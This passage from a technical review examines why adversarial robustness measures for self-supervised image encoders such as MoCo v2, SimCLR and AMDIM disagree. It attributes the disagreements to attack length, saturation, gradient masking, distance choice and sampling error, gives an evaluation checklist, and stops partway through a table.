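Adversarial training of MoCo v2 gave a much more uniform result. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained it for 10 more passes over ImageNet images, adding attacked versions to each batch. They produced three variants, one each with targeted, untargeted and loss-based attacks. The loss-based attack raises MoCo v2's contrastive training loss across the whole batch.

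| Measure | Standard MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile, 5 steps | 65.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.90% | 75.35% | 30.35% | 3.40% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.51% | 62.79% | 64.83% | 71.65% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.00% | 17.00% | 35.60% | 64.40% |
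| Overlap risk | 91.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.50% | 61.54% | 67.50% | 76.00% |
| Linear-probe accuracy on clean images | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |

All three variants beat standard MoCo v2 on every robustness measure. Where the variants are not tied, the loss-based one ranks first, the untargeted one second and the targeted one third. Accuracy on clean images follows the reverse order, and the most robust variant loses about 10 percentage points.

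Training on the same kind of attack as the test could explain part of the gain for the targeted and untargeted variants. But the loss-based variant trained on a different attack and still did best on both kinds of test. All three variants also got better certificates than standard MoCo v2 from center smoothing, which relies on random noise instead of gradients.

These gains are large compared with the differences between standard encoders. The seven margins in the first table span about 31 percentage points, from Nonsem to PixPro, and the weakest adversarially trained variant is another 57 points above PixPro. An improvement that large shows up on almost any reasonable measure, but the differences between standard encoders are small enough that the choice of measure can determine which one looks better.

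The choice of encoders affects how well the measures seem to agree. Adding the three variants to the seven standard encoders raises the correlation between breakaway and overlap risk from −0.25 to 0.50. The two measures still disagree as much as before on the original seven, but the variants score well on both, which raises the overall correlation.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar effect in another field. Sparse autoencoders break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The average rank correlation between the benchmark's metrics was 0.44 when it compared very different designs, but only 0.08 for variants of a single design. Two versions of the same metric that differed only in how many features they used had a correlation of −0.4.

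Size is only part of the explanation. The three MoCo v2 variants may agree partly because they share an architecture and most of their training, and differ from standard MoCo v2 in only one respect. A large improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee improvement on the others. For example, the same adversarial training sharply cut MoCo v3's overlap risk but raised its breakaway risk. An encoder that is far ahead on several different measures is very probably more robust, but a large lead on only one is much weaker evidence.

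### Three corrections to the paper's text

Three statements in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's text don't match their own tables.

1. They write that AMDIM has the worst nearest-neighbour accuracy of the standard self-supervised encoders. In the table, its 0.10% is tied with SimCLR for the best. The practical difference is negligible, since the others score zero, but AMDIM is not last.
2. They write that on every label-free measure, the worst adversarially trained model beats the best standard one. This is not true of breakaway risk. SimCLR, without adversarial training, scores 0.039%, while the targeted variant of MoCo v2 scores 0.049%. The claim does hold for the other measures in the paper's two main robustness tables.
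3. They write that MAE has the lowest breakaway risk of all the standard models. Six of the other eight have a lower one, including MoCo v3. MAE does have the lowest overlap risk and the largest margin, as the same sentence states.

Each of these errors in the text makes the measures look more consistent than they are, though none changes the paper's main conclusion that no standard encoder is best on everything. The first gives AMDIM the same last place on two related measures, the second removes an exception to the benefits of adversarial training, and the third adds breakaway risk to the measures on which MAE leads.

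### Evidence from newer encoders

Later studies of newer encoders cover only parts of the 2022 comparison. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the representations of DINO and DINOv2 but judged the damage by performance on downstream tasks. They left out SimCLR and SimSiam because preliminary tests found their representations too poor for segmentation or depth estimation, which limits the relevance of the older rankings to such applications. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) combines certified and attack-based measures for three newer image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. Its attack-based measure is the share of images whose representation keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original. Unlike breakaway or overlap risk, it doesn't compare an image with other images.

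*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses three label-free measures to compare how four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders respond to ordinary image changes such as compression and blur, not adversarial attacks. Two measures use the largest difference between the representations of any two altered versions of an image, one in cosine similarity and the other in straight-line distance. The third is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all the versions.

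Liu and colleagues report consistent findings across the three measures, but part of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed. Their encoders produce representations of length 1, so the straight-line measure is the square root of the cosine measure, and the two must rank any set of encoders in the same order for a given image. All three measure how widely the versions of one image spread out, without accounting for how close other images are. Their agreement doesn't conflict with the 2022 results, where the measures that disagree make different comparisons.

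The type of image change affected the ranking more than the choice of measure did. With JPEG compression, the large DINOv2 encoder was more stable, with an average radius of 0.038, compared with 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size and architecture. With defocus blur, the order reversed (0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP), so even a single measure may not show which encoder is more stable overall.

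Yang and Zhou (2026) report adversarial results for newer encoders in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*. They altered images so that a CLIP-type encoder would place them close to the text description of a chosen class. They then measured how similar the representation became to the target and whether an independent classifier found more evidence of the target class in the altered image. Ordinary CLIP and two adversarially trained versions ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. Ordinary CLIP reached the highest similarity to the target, but the independent classifier found the least evidence of the target class in its altered images.

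A complete reversal among three encoders would occur by chance one time in six, and Yang and Zhou found no consistent relation between the two results across all six encoders in the study. They compared a different pair of measures from the 2022 benchmark, but their results also show that a targeted attack's success in representation space can't replace other kinds of evidence when ranking encoders.

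Measures that use labels can disagree in this way too. Çağatan and colleagues used labels to test eight frozen encoders, seven self-supervised and one supervised, on several tasks. In their published scores under attack, the rank correlation is 0.74 between ImageNet and a group of other classification datasets, but −0.02 between ImageNet and object detection. MoCo v3 came first on ImageNet and fourth on detection, while DINO came sixth on ImageNet and first on detection. The attacks differed between tasks, and the researchers consider all the encoders similarly vulnerable on detection, so the detection ranks may partly reflect small differences.

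Results from specialised imaging are mixed. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) found that encoders for microscope images of cells ranked differently under different evaluation metrics, and advises treating any ranking from a single metric as tentative. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 for three robustness scores, across 20 encoders for medical tissue images and three image collections. Those correlations come from almost three times as many encoders as the 2022 benchmark used, so some sets of robustness measures clearly agree. Even in that study, encoders that matched on one score could differ sharply on another.

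## Differences that come from the test settings

An encoder can change rank between two tests because the tests measure different things. It can also change rank because one attack was too short, the tests used different distances, or the gap between two encoders was within sampling error. Simple arithmetic on published figures is often enough to detect these three artefacts. Several rank changes in the 2022 benchmark are at least partly due to them.

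### How far an attack can travel

After its random start, a PGD attack can move each pixel value by at most the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used a step size of 0.001, so five steps move a value by at most 0.005. At ε = 0.05, the random start itself moves each value by 0.025 on average, which is five times as far.

A five-step score therefore reflects random noise followed by a short search, not the worst change that the budget permits. The search may still cause much of the damage, because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out, while the attack's steps are all chosen for the same objective. The published scores don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the search.

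The most damaging perturbations often push many pixel values to the limit of the budget. After a random start, a value can be anywhere from 0 to 2ε away from the limit it is moving toward. The table shows the share of values that could reach that limit if every step went in the same direction, ignoring pixels that are already nearly black or white.

| Steps of 0.001 | Furthest movement from the start | Values that can reach the limit, ε = 0.05 | Values that can reach the limit, ε = 0.10 |
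|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.025 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 0.050 | 50% | 25% |

Even the longest attack in the benchmark leaves half the values short of the limit at the smaller budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget divided by the step size. It reports that attacks with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. By that rule, 100 such steps correspond to about 625 steps of 0.001 at ε = 0.05, and 1,250 at ε = 0.10. These figures are based on classifiers, so they give only an order of magnitude for attacks on representations.

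### Signs of an unfinished search

Every perturbation permitted at ε = 0.05 is also permitted at ε = 0.10, so the worst possible damage can't shrink as ε grows. If the measured damage does shrink, the attack is probably flawed, according to Carlini and colleagues.

In the 2022 benchmark, several encoders appeared more robust to the larger attack because their universal quantile was lower. After five steps, PixPro's quantile was 14.35% at ε = 0.05 but 11.25% at ε = 0.10, and the quantiles for SimSiam and Nonsem also fell. After ten steps, five of the seven encoders had a lower quantile at the larger budget.

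On all seven encoders, the targeted attacks were weaker at the larger budget, when they should have been stronger. Every encoder had a better relative quantile at ε = 0.10 than at ε = 0.05, whether the attack took 5, 10 or 50 steps. For example, AMDIM's score after 50 steps rose from 44.28% to 47.28%. The likely cause is the random start, which moves each value twice as far in an arbitrary direction at the larger budget, while the steps that follow are no larger. The 50-step attack did behave as expected on the three adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2, whose relative quantiles fell by three to four percentage points at the larger budget.

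Another sign is a ranking that changes as the attack gets longer. SimCLR has the second-best universal quantile after five steps and the second-worst after ten. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between the five-step and ten-step results is 0.50. The relative quantile gives a steadier order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between 5 and 50 steps, but its values were still falling when the attack ended. Between steps 30 and 50, SimSiam's dropped from 44.1% to 28.1% and ResNet50's from 33.5% to 27.4%, so a longer attack could reverse their order.

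Once an attack's search has finished, adding steps barely changes the measured accuracy. *MemLoss* (2025) tested an image classifier with attacks of increasing length and reports an accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000.

### Saturated scores

Running the 2022 attack for longer creates a different problem, because the universal quantile can't exceed 100%. The table shows how the quantile changed with attack length at ε = 0.05.

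| Encoder | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.2% | 68.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 85.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SimCLR | 43.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| MoCo v3, loss-based adversarial training | 0.1% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| MoCo v2, loss-based adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

By 50 steps, every standard encoder in the benchmark scores 99.9%, so the scores cannot rank them. Scores can also saturate at the low end, as they do for the three adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2 after five steps.

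A short attack can make an encoder look much more robust than it is. With the adversarially trained MoCo v3, the typical displacement after ten steps is smaller than almost every distance between clean images, but after 30 steps it is larger than almost all of them.

Shortening the attack spreads the scores out again, but the ranking then depends on where the search happened to stop. Reducing the budget is better because the attack can run until its results settle, and the score then measures the damage possible within that budget.

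### Measures tested with attacks of different lengths

Breakaway risk is measured with 25-step attacks and overlap risk with 10-step attacks. AMDIM ranks last on breakaway risk and first on overlap risk, but the attacks behind these rankings differ in length as well as in aim. Only a rerun with matched settings could show how much each difference contributes.

The paper reports some measures at several attack lengths, which shows the effect of matching lengths. Overlap risk and the relative quantile have a rank correlation of 0.86 when the relative quantile comes from 50 steps, but 0.96 when both come from 10. Attack length can also increase disagreement. The correlation between the universal quantile and breakaway risk is 0.14 with the five-step quantile and −0.54 with the ten-step one. Six of the seven ten-step quantiles lie between 98% and 99.9%, so the second correlation depends on very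 small differences.

### Gradient masking

Extra steps help only if the gradient points in a useful direction. When it doesn't, a network can look robust even though damaging inputs exist, a problem called gradient masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this. An operation such as rounding can leave the gradient missing or incorrect. Random changes to the input or the network can make the gradient differ from one calculation to the next. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink almost to zero or become extremely large. The paper examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on such effects. Its adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

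An attack with an unlimited budget can reveal masking. Against a classifier, it should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a small ResNet classifier that still appeared 16% robust when an iterative attack could change every pixel by the full range. The equivalent test for an encoder is a targeted attack with an unlimited budget, which should reduce the relative quantile to zero because the attacker could submit the target image itself.

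Another warning sign is a single-step attack that does more damage than an iterative one, which either masking or small steps can cause. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a neural network that detects phishing links. Its accuracy, averaged over budgets up to 0.30, was 61.0% under a one-step attack and 72.5% under ten steps of PGD. The one-step attack moved each input value by the whole budget, whereas ten PGD steps of 0.01 could move it by at most 0.10. Rajhans and Khawarev varied the step size and traced the anomaly to it.

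Attacks that don't use the network's own gradient provide a further check, because they have less information than PGD and should normally do less damage. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found that a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD on every type of model tested except one, which it identifies as a case of gradient masking.

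Gradient-free attacks can fail too. Some estimate the gradient from how the output responds to small changes in the input, which doesn't work when the output stays constant over small regions. Rajhans and Khawarev found that one such attack barely affected a decision-tree model, whose averaged accuracy stayed at 98%, while an attack based on random search cut that accuracy to 36%. A useful second attack therefore has to search differently from the first.

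Even a result that has stopped changing isn't proof of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a defence with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack:

1. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%.
2. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Further steps made no difference.
3. Repeating the 250-step attack three times for each image reduced it to 7%.
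4. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

In the 2022 benchmark, the damage kept increasing with the number of steps, which suggests that the searches were too short, not that the gradients were useless. Gradient masking is still possible in individual encoders. Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge this risk, so they added center-smoothing certificates. They leave gradient-free attacks to future work.

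### Which encoders need a longer attack

Huang and colleagues measured how much the number of attack steps matters for 42 frozen encoders, including versions of ResNet, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained a linear head on each, using labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked the same 994 images with 10 and 200 steps. An image survives if the correct class still outscores the class that was its closest competitor before the attack. The survival rate covers only images that the head classified correctly before the attack.

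Their attacks scaled the step size to the budget, using one quarter and one tenth of ε, which the 2022 attacks did not do. Even at the smaller size, ten steps could reach the edge of the budget from the original image. They tried five starts with each step size and kept the most damaging result for each image.

Ten steps were still far too few for some encoders. The survival rate of ViT-B/16, a supervised vision transformer, fell from 60.1% under the short attack to 8.4% under the long one, while a small DINO transformer lost only 2.0 percentage points. An encoder's survival rate under the short attack did not predict how much it would drop under the long one (rank correlation −0.006).

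A statistic that Huang and colleagues call drift predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.811. It uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of its closest competitor. For each image:

drift = (margin lost to the iterative attack − margin lost to a one-step attack) / L

Here L is the largest loss that the gradient at the clean image predicts for any perturbation within the budget. Dividing by L makes encoders with different score scales comparable. Without this division, the correlation is only 0.580.

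Suppose two images both have L = 4. The first has a clean margin of 6, and loses 3 to the one-step attack and 5 to the ten-step attack. The second has a clean margin of 4 and loses 3 to both. Each image survives the ten-step attack with a margin of 1, so they count the same in the survival rate. But the first has a drift of 0.5 and the second has a drift of zero. On the first image, the ten-step attack found damage that the initial gradient direction missed, and more steps may find more.

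Huang and colleagues checked this explanation on 600 saved perturbations. Drift had a correlation of 0.98 with the extra damage that came from leaving the initial gradient direction. In a subset of 20 encoders, those with high drift after 10 steps tended to show the largest further increase by 200 steps.

This makes drift useful for deciding which encoders to test further. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points under the longer attack. A tester who could run it on only 11 encoders would find 11 of these 17 by choosing those with the highest median drift. Choosing by highest short-attack survival would find five, about as many as random selection. Testing fewer encoders can save considerable compute, because the long attacks took 41.03 GPU-hours in total and the short ones 2.15.

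The result held up in several checks. The correlation was 0.882 in a separate group of 11 encoders and 0.819 with a per-pixel budget. Extending the attack to 500 steps barely changed the order of the losses. Huang and colleagues also resampled whole model families to allow for similarities between related encoders. This gave a 95% interval for the correlation from 0.42 to 0.95, so the relationship is well supported but its strength is uncertain.

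Saturation also weakens the correlation between drift and later loss. With a per-pixel budget of 0.25/255, the median encoder kept 67% of its images after ten steps, and the correlation was 0.84. At 1/255, the median encoder kept only 6%, so it had little left to lose, and the correlation fell to 0.39.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of drift that needs labels. A label-free version is easy to define for targeted attacks by replacing the margin with the distance to the target, but their results don't show whether it would work as well. The formula can't be applied directly to untargeted attacks because it divides by the change predicted from the gradient at the clean image. That predicted change is zero, since the displacement is at its minimum there.

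### The choice of distance

In their appendix, Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure the same attacked images by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, cosine similarity, and maximum-coordinate distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate.

The table gives the results of the five-step attacks at ε = 0.05. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 the most robust.

| Encoder | Relative quantile, Euclidean (higher is better) | Relative quantile, maximum-coordinate (higher is better) | Cosine similarity to the original, untargeted attack (higher is better) | Cosine similarity to the target, targeted attack (lower is better) |
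|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.4% (5) | 70.3% (4) | 0.72 (3) | 0.77 (5) |
| PixPro | 80.5% (2) | 85.5% (2) | 0.88 (2) | 0.89 (6) |
| AMDIM | 80.8% (1) | 62.0% (7) | 0.44 (6) | 0.49 (3) |
| SimCLR | 75.0% (3) | 89.4% (1) | 0.63 (4) | 0.40 (2) |
| SimSiam | 73.3% (4) | 76.0% (3) | 0.30 (7) | 0.09 (1) |
| Nonsem | 61.5% (7) | 62.2% (6) | 0.97 (1) | 0.98 (7) |
| MoCo v2 | 65.6% (6) | 65.2% (5) | 0.49 (5) | 0.57 (4) |

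AMDIM ranks first by Euclidean distance and last by maximum-coordinate distance, although both distances are measured on the same perturbed images. The other six encoders keep almost the same order. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.21 with AMDIM and 0.94 without it.

A few large coordinates could produce this pattern. Suppose two representations differ by 6 in one coordinate and by 2 in each of 16 others, so their Euclidean distance is 10. If an attack reduces the large difference to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, 85% of the Euclidean distance remains but only 50% of the maximum-coordinate distance. AMDIM's representations may behave similarly, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

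Raw cosine similarity causes a more serious problem, because it ranks the encoders in nearly opposite orders under the untargeted and targeted attacks, with a correlation of −0.89. Nonsem looks the most robust under the untargeted attack, because the attacked image keeps a similarity of 0.97 to its original, but the least robust under the targeted attack, where the attacked image reaches a similarity of 0.98 to the target.

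This would happen if all of Nonsem's representations were nearly parallel, because any two images would then have a high similarity, with or without an attack. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Raw cosine scores therefore need to be compared with the similarity between unrelated clean images. Subtracting the average representation first, as Pulfer and colleagues do, removes the shared direction. Converting the score to a quantile of clean similarities would also put encoders on a common scale. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, makes neither adjustment. At that threshold, the typical Nonsem image would pass even after 50 steps, with a similarity of 0.73, while the typical SimSiam image would fail after five.

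The distance used in the attack matters too. All the attacks in the table targeted Euclidean distance, so the other columns may understate the effect of attacks that target those distances. Petrov and Kwiatkowska included cosine similarity because some of the standard encoders were trained with a cosine-based objective, and a Euclidean comparison might have favoured the versions adversarially trained with Euclidean attacks. The adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2 also did better on cosine similarity, so that improvement doesn't depend on the choice of distance.

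### Sampling error

AMDIM and SimCLR each have a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 0.1%, which is one image out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is almost zero to about 0.6%. An encoder that scores zero could still have a true accuracy of 0.3% or slightly more, so the result doesn't separate these two encoders from the other five.

For any measure that counts successes or failures, the standard error is easy to calculate from the published share p and the number of cases n:

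standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

PixPro and SimSiam are effectively tied on overlap risk. An overlap risk near 40%, measured on 1,000 pairs, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The two encoders differ by 1.07 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points if the two samples are independent. For a difference of this size to be significant at the 5% level, each encoder would have to be tested on about 16,000 pairs.

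AMDIM leads PixPro by 5.35 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. That lead would be significant if this were the one comparison planned in advance, but seven encoders allow 21 comparisons, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for that many.

Testing both encoders on the same pairs can give a more precise comparison, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose one encoder has 11 more overlaps than the other. If they disagree on about 400 pairs, chance could easily produce that difference. If they disagree on only 15, with 13 overlaps for one and 2 for the other, chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 100. The overall percentages can be the same in both cases, so testers need to publish the result for each pair.

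Breakaway risk uses far more comparisons, because it compares each attacked image with every other image in PASS, but these comparisons aren't independent. All those for one attacked image depend on the same perturbation. SimCLR's entire score of 0.039% could come from a single attacked image that ended up closer to 39% of the collection than to its original.

Bootstrapping can estimate the uncertainty of breakaway risk and medians. The tester draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 attacked ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate confidence interval. To compare two encoders, the tester scores both on the same draw each time and records the difference.

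### A checklist for a change of rank

1. Multiply the number of steps by the step size. If the result is less than 2ε, some pixel values can't cross the budget.
2. Double the number of steps, and repeat the attack from several random starts, until neither the scores nor the ranking changes.
3. Check that a larger budget never does less damage.
4. If most scores are close to the top or bottom of the scale, change the budget, not the length of the attack.
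5. Try random noise, a one-step attack and a gradient-free attack. If any of them does more damage than PGD, the PGD result is unreliable.
6. Use the same budget and number of steps for all the measures being compared.
7. Use the same distance in the attack and in the score, and compare raw cosine similarities with those of unrelated clean images.
8. Calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the encoders, and treat them as tied if it includes zero.

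## Why properly run measures still disagree

Longer attacks, matched settings and larger samples would resolve some of the contradictions in the 2022 benchmark, but others would remain because the measures capture different properties of an encoder. For example, an attack can move an image's representation a long way without bringing it near any other image's representation, or move it only a short way but past another image's representation.

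### Length and direction

Let r be the clean representation of the attacked image and r′ that of another image. Let Δ be the displacement, now written as a vector, so that the attacked representation is r + Δ. Its distance from r is |Δ|, and its distance from r′ is |Δ − (r′ − r)|. It is therefore closer to r′ than to its own original when

|Δ − (r′ − r)|² < |Δ|²

Expanding the left side gives |Δ|² − 2Δ·(r′ − r) + |r′ − r|². The term |Δ|² cancels, which leaves

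2Δ·(r′ − r) > |r′ − r|²

The dot product equals |Δ| |r′ − r| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the displacement and the direction from r to r′. Dividing both sides by 2|Δ| |r′ − r| gives the condition for a breakaway under straight-line distance:

cos θ > |r′ − r| / (2|Δ|)

Unlike the universal quantile, breakaway risk therefore depends on the displacement's angle as well as its length |Δ|, and on how far away the other images are. The table shows how closely a displacement must point towards another image to end up nearer to it.

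| Distance to the other image | Cosine must exceed | Angle must be smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the displacement | 0.05 | 87° |
| 0.5 times | 0.25 | 76° |
| Equal to the displacement | 0.50 | 60° |
| 1.5 times | 0.75 | 41° |
| 2 times or more | 1.00 | No angle is small enough |

In this example, two encoders, A and B, both represent three clean images as (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The pairwise distances are 4, 4 and about 5.7. An untargeted attack on the first image moves its representation to (0, −6) with encoder A and to (2.5, 0) with encoder B.

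| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 6 | 2.5 |
| Universal quantile (lower is better) | 100% | 0% |
| Distance from the attacked image to (4, 0) | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the attacked image to (0, 4) | 10 | 4.7 |
| Contribution to breakaway risk (lower is better) | 0% | 50% |

Encoder A has the worst possible universal quantile but no breakaway. Its displacement is at right angles to the direction of (4, 0) and points directly away from (0, 4), so even a much longer displacement would leave the embedding closer to its original than to either point. Encoder B has the best possible quantile, but its displacement points at (4, 0), with a cosine of 1 where breakaway requires only 4/5. A better search can't reconcile these scores, because both are already exact.

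The standard encoders in the 2022 benchmark look more like encoder A. All seven ResNet-based encoders have a universal quantile of 99.9% after 30 steps, while their breakaway risks, measured after 25 steps, lie between 0.039% and 0.414%. For a typical attacked image, nearly all other images are therefore closer to the original than the attacked version is. Passing any of these closer images requires a cosine above a threshold that is at most 0.5, yet the attack passes fewer than one in 200. The displacement must therefore point at least 60° away from almost all the other images.

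If an attack gave each image the representation of another image picked at random, that representation would be no closer to the original image's than to any other random image's, and breakaway risk would be about 50%. A risk below 0.5% means that the attacked representations don't land where those of randomly chosen clean images would.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an attack can move an image's representation a long way and still leave it closer to its original than to another image. A ResNet50 outputs 2,048 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero. If the displacement is exactly perpendicular to the direction of another image, then by Pythagoras' theorem the attacked representation is further from that image than from its original, however long the displacement is. Real representations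 vary much more in some directions than in others, so the comparison with random directions exaggerates how easily this happens.

More recent work supports the idea that attacks push representations out of the region that clean images occupy. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a CLIP encoder and found that the attacked representations extended further into directions that clean images rarely use. Reconstructions from the ten main directions of variation among clean images were also less accurate for attacked representations than for clean ones. The attacks also shifted the distribution along the main directions, so the movement was not purely outward.

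Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that an attacked image is, on average, further from a random clean image than its original was. The proof assumes that clean representations lie close to a surface in the space and that attacked ones lie more than three times as far from it. Breakaways are still possible. If an attack moves an image from (0, 0) to (9, 0), its distance from an image at (4, 0) grows from 4 to 5, but it is now closer to that image than to its original, which is 9 units away. They also found that the representations of vision-language encoders are concentrated in fewer directions than those of a supervised ResNet50, so the pattern may be weaker in the encoders of the 2022 benchmark.

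### When length and neighbours agree

In one recent experiment, displacement and neighbour recovery gave mostly the same ranking. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) used one-step attacks to compare 48 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It divided the average displacement by the median distance between clean images, and measured neighbour recovery as the share of attacked images whose original is among their ten nearest clean images. At the three largest attack budgets, the networks trained on the weakest of three attacks had both the largest average displacement and the lowest recovery.

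The number of dimensions may explain part of this agreement. Ismalej and colleagues calculated these scores on a three-dimensional map of the representations, where a displaced point has few directions in which to move without passing other points. At the second-largest budget, the networks with an average displacement of 0.153 on the map recovered only 55% of their originals. In the original 64-dimensional layer, at the same budget, networks trained and tested on another attack had a similar displacement, 0.145, but recovered 99.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks are different and the map distorts distances. But it fits the cosine condition, since extra dimensions let a representation move just as far while passing fewer neighbours.

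In the same 64-dimensional results, a statistical test of whether the attacked images as a group had the same distribution as the clean ones gave an average p-value of 0.009. The distribution had detectably changed, even though almost every attacked image was still near its original. Conversely, if attacks made pairs of images swap representations, the distribution would stay exactly the same, but every image would be in the wrong place.

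### Furthest reach and nearest reach

For each image, the budget permits a set of perturbed versions, which the encoder maps to a region around the clean representation. An untargeted attack searches this region for the point furthest from the clean representation, while a targeted attack searches it for the point nearest another image's representation. Even if both searches were perfect, neither result would determine the other. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* accordingly treats controlling where a representation ends up as a stricter aim than disrupting it.

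Suppose that an attack on encoder A can move the first image only along the line from (0, 0) to (0, −6), and an attack on encoder B only along the line from (0, 0) to (2.5, 0). With encoder A, a targeted attack can't bring the image closer to either of the other images, so the relative quantile is 100% for both targets. With encoder B, an attack aimed at (4, 0) leaves 1.5 of the original 4 units of distance, so the relative quantile is 37.5%. Encoder A is therefore better at preventing impersonation, even though an attack can move the image up to 6 units with encoder A and only 2.5 with encoder B.

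The shape of the region can also make breakaway risk arbitrary. Suppose an attack on encoder C can move the first image up to 3 units in any direction. Every point on the circle of radius 3 is an equally good result for an untargeted attack. If the search ends at (0, −3), the attacked image passes neither of the other two images, and its contribution to breakaway risk is 0%. If it ends at (3, 0), the attacked image passes one and the contribution is 50%. If it ends halfway between the directions of the two images, at about (2.1, 2.1), it passes both and the contribution is 100%. The encoder and the displacement are the same in all three cases.

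A short reach limits every kind of failure. If an attack can move the representation of x by at most |Δ|, the result is still at least D(x, y) − |Δ| away from the target y. If the reach of every image is less than half its distance to any other image, neither a breakaway nor an overlap is possible.

This explains why adversarial training improved all the measures together for MoCo v2. After 50 steps, the typical displacement in the loss-based variant was longer than only 3.4% of clean distances, which left little room for any kind of failure. The standard encoders had much longer displacements, so their other scores depend on the direction of the displacement and the shape of the region.

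Shortening displacements doesn't always lower breakaway risk, as MoCo v3 shows. Adversarial training reduced its overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, depending on the variant, but raised its breakaway risk from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%. Yet the displacements became shorter relative to clean distances. The universal quantile fell from 99.0% to between 0.5% and 36.0% after ten steps, and after 30 steps it was still slightly lower than before training.

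A shorter displacement meets the cosine condition only if it points more directly at another image. The attacks on the adversarially trained versions must therefore point more directly at other images, or the attacked images must have closer neighbours than before, relative to the typical distance. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the adversarial training may have been too mild for MoCo v3. That could explain a small improvement, but not why breakaway risk got worse.

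AMDIM combines a low overlap risk with a high breakaway risk even without adversarial training. This may be because its longest displacements lead towards a small, crowded group of representations. An untargeted attack would then move an image past many others, while a targeted attack would rarely have one of those others as its randomly chosen target. A few badly affected images could produce the same average, and the different attack lengths may also contribute. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't report the directions of the displacements. Recording which images each attacked image passes would test them directly.

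### Averages and counts

Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy come from the same attacked images and the same distances, but they can rank two encoders in opposite orders. SimCLR beats the MoCo v2 variant trained on targeted attacks on breakaway risk (0.039% against 0.049%), but its nearest-neighbour accuracy is 0.1%, against 17.0% for the MoCo v2 variant.

PASS contains 1,440,191 images (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021), so these figures mean that with SimCLR, an attacked image has on average about 560 other images closer to it than its original. With the MoCo v2 variant the average is about 710, but 170 of the 1,000 attacked images have none, so the other 830 have about 850 each on average.

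Two hypothetical encoders show how an average and a count can disagree in this way. Each is tested on ten attacked images, which are compared with 10,000 other images.

| | Closer images for each attacked image | Breakaway risk (lower is better) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even risk | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.04% | 0% |
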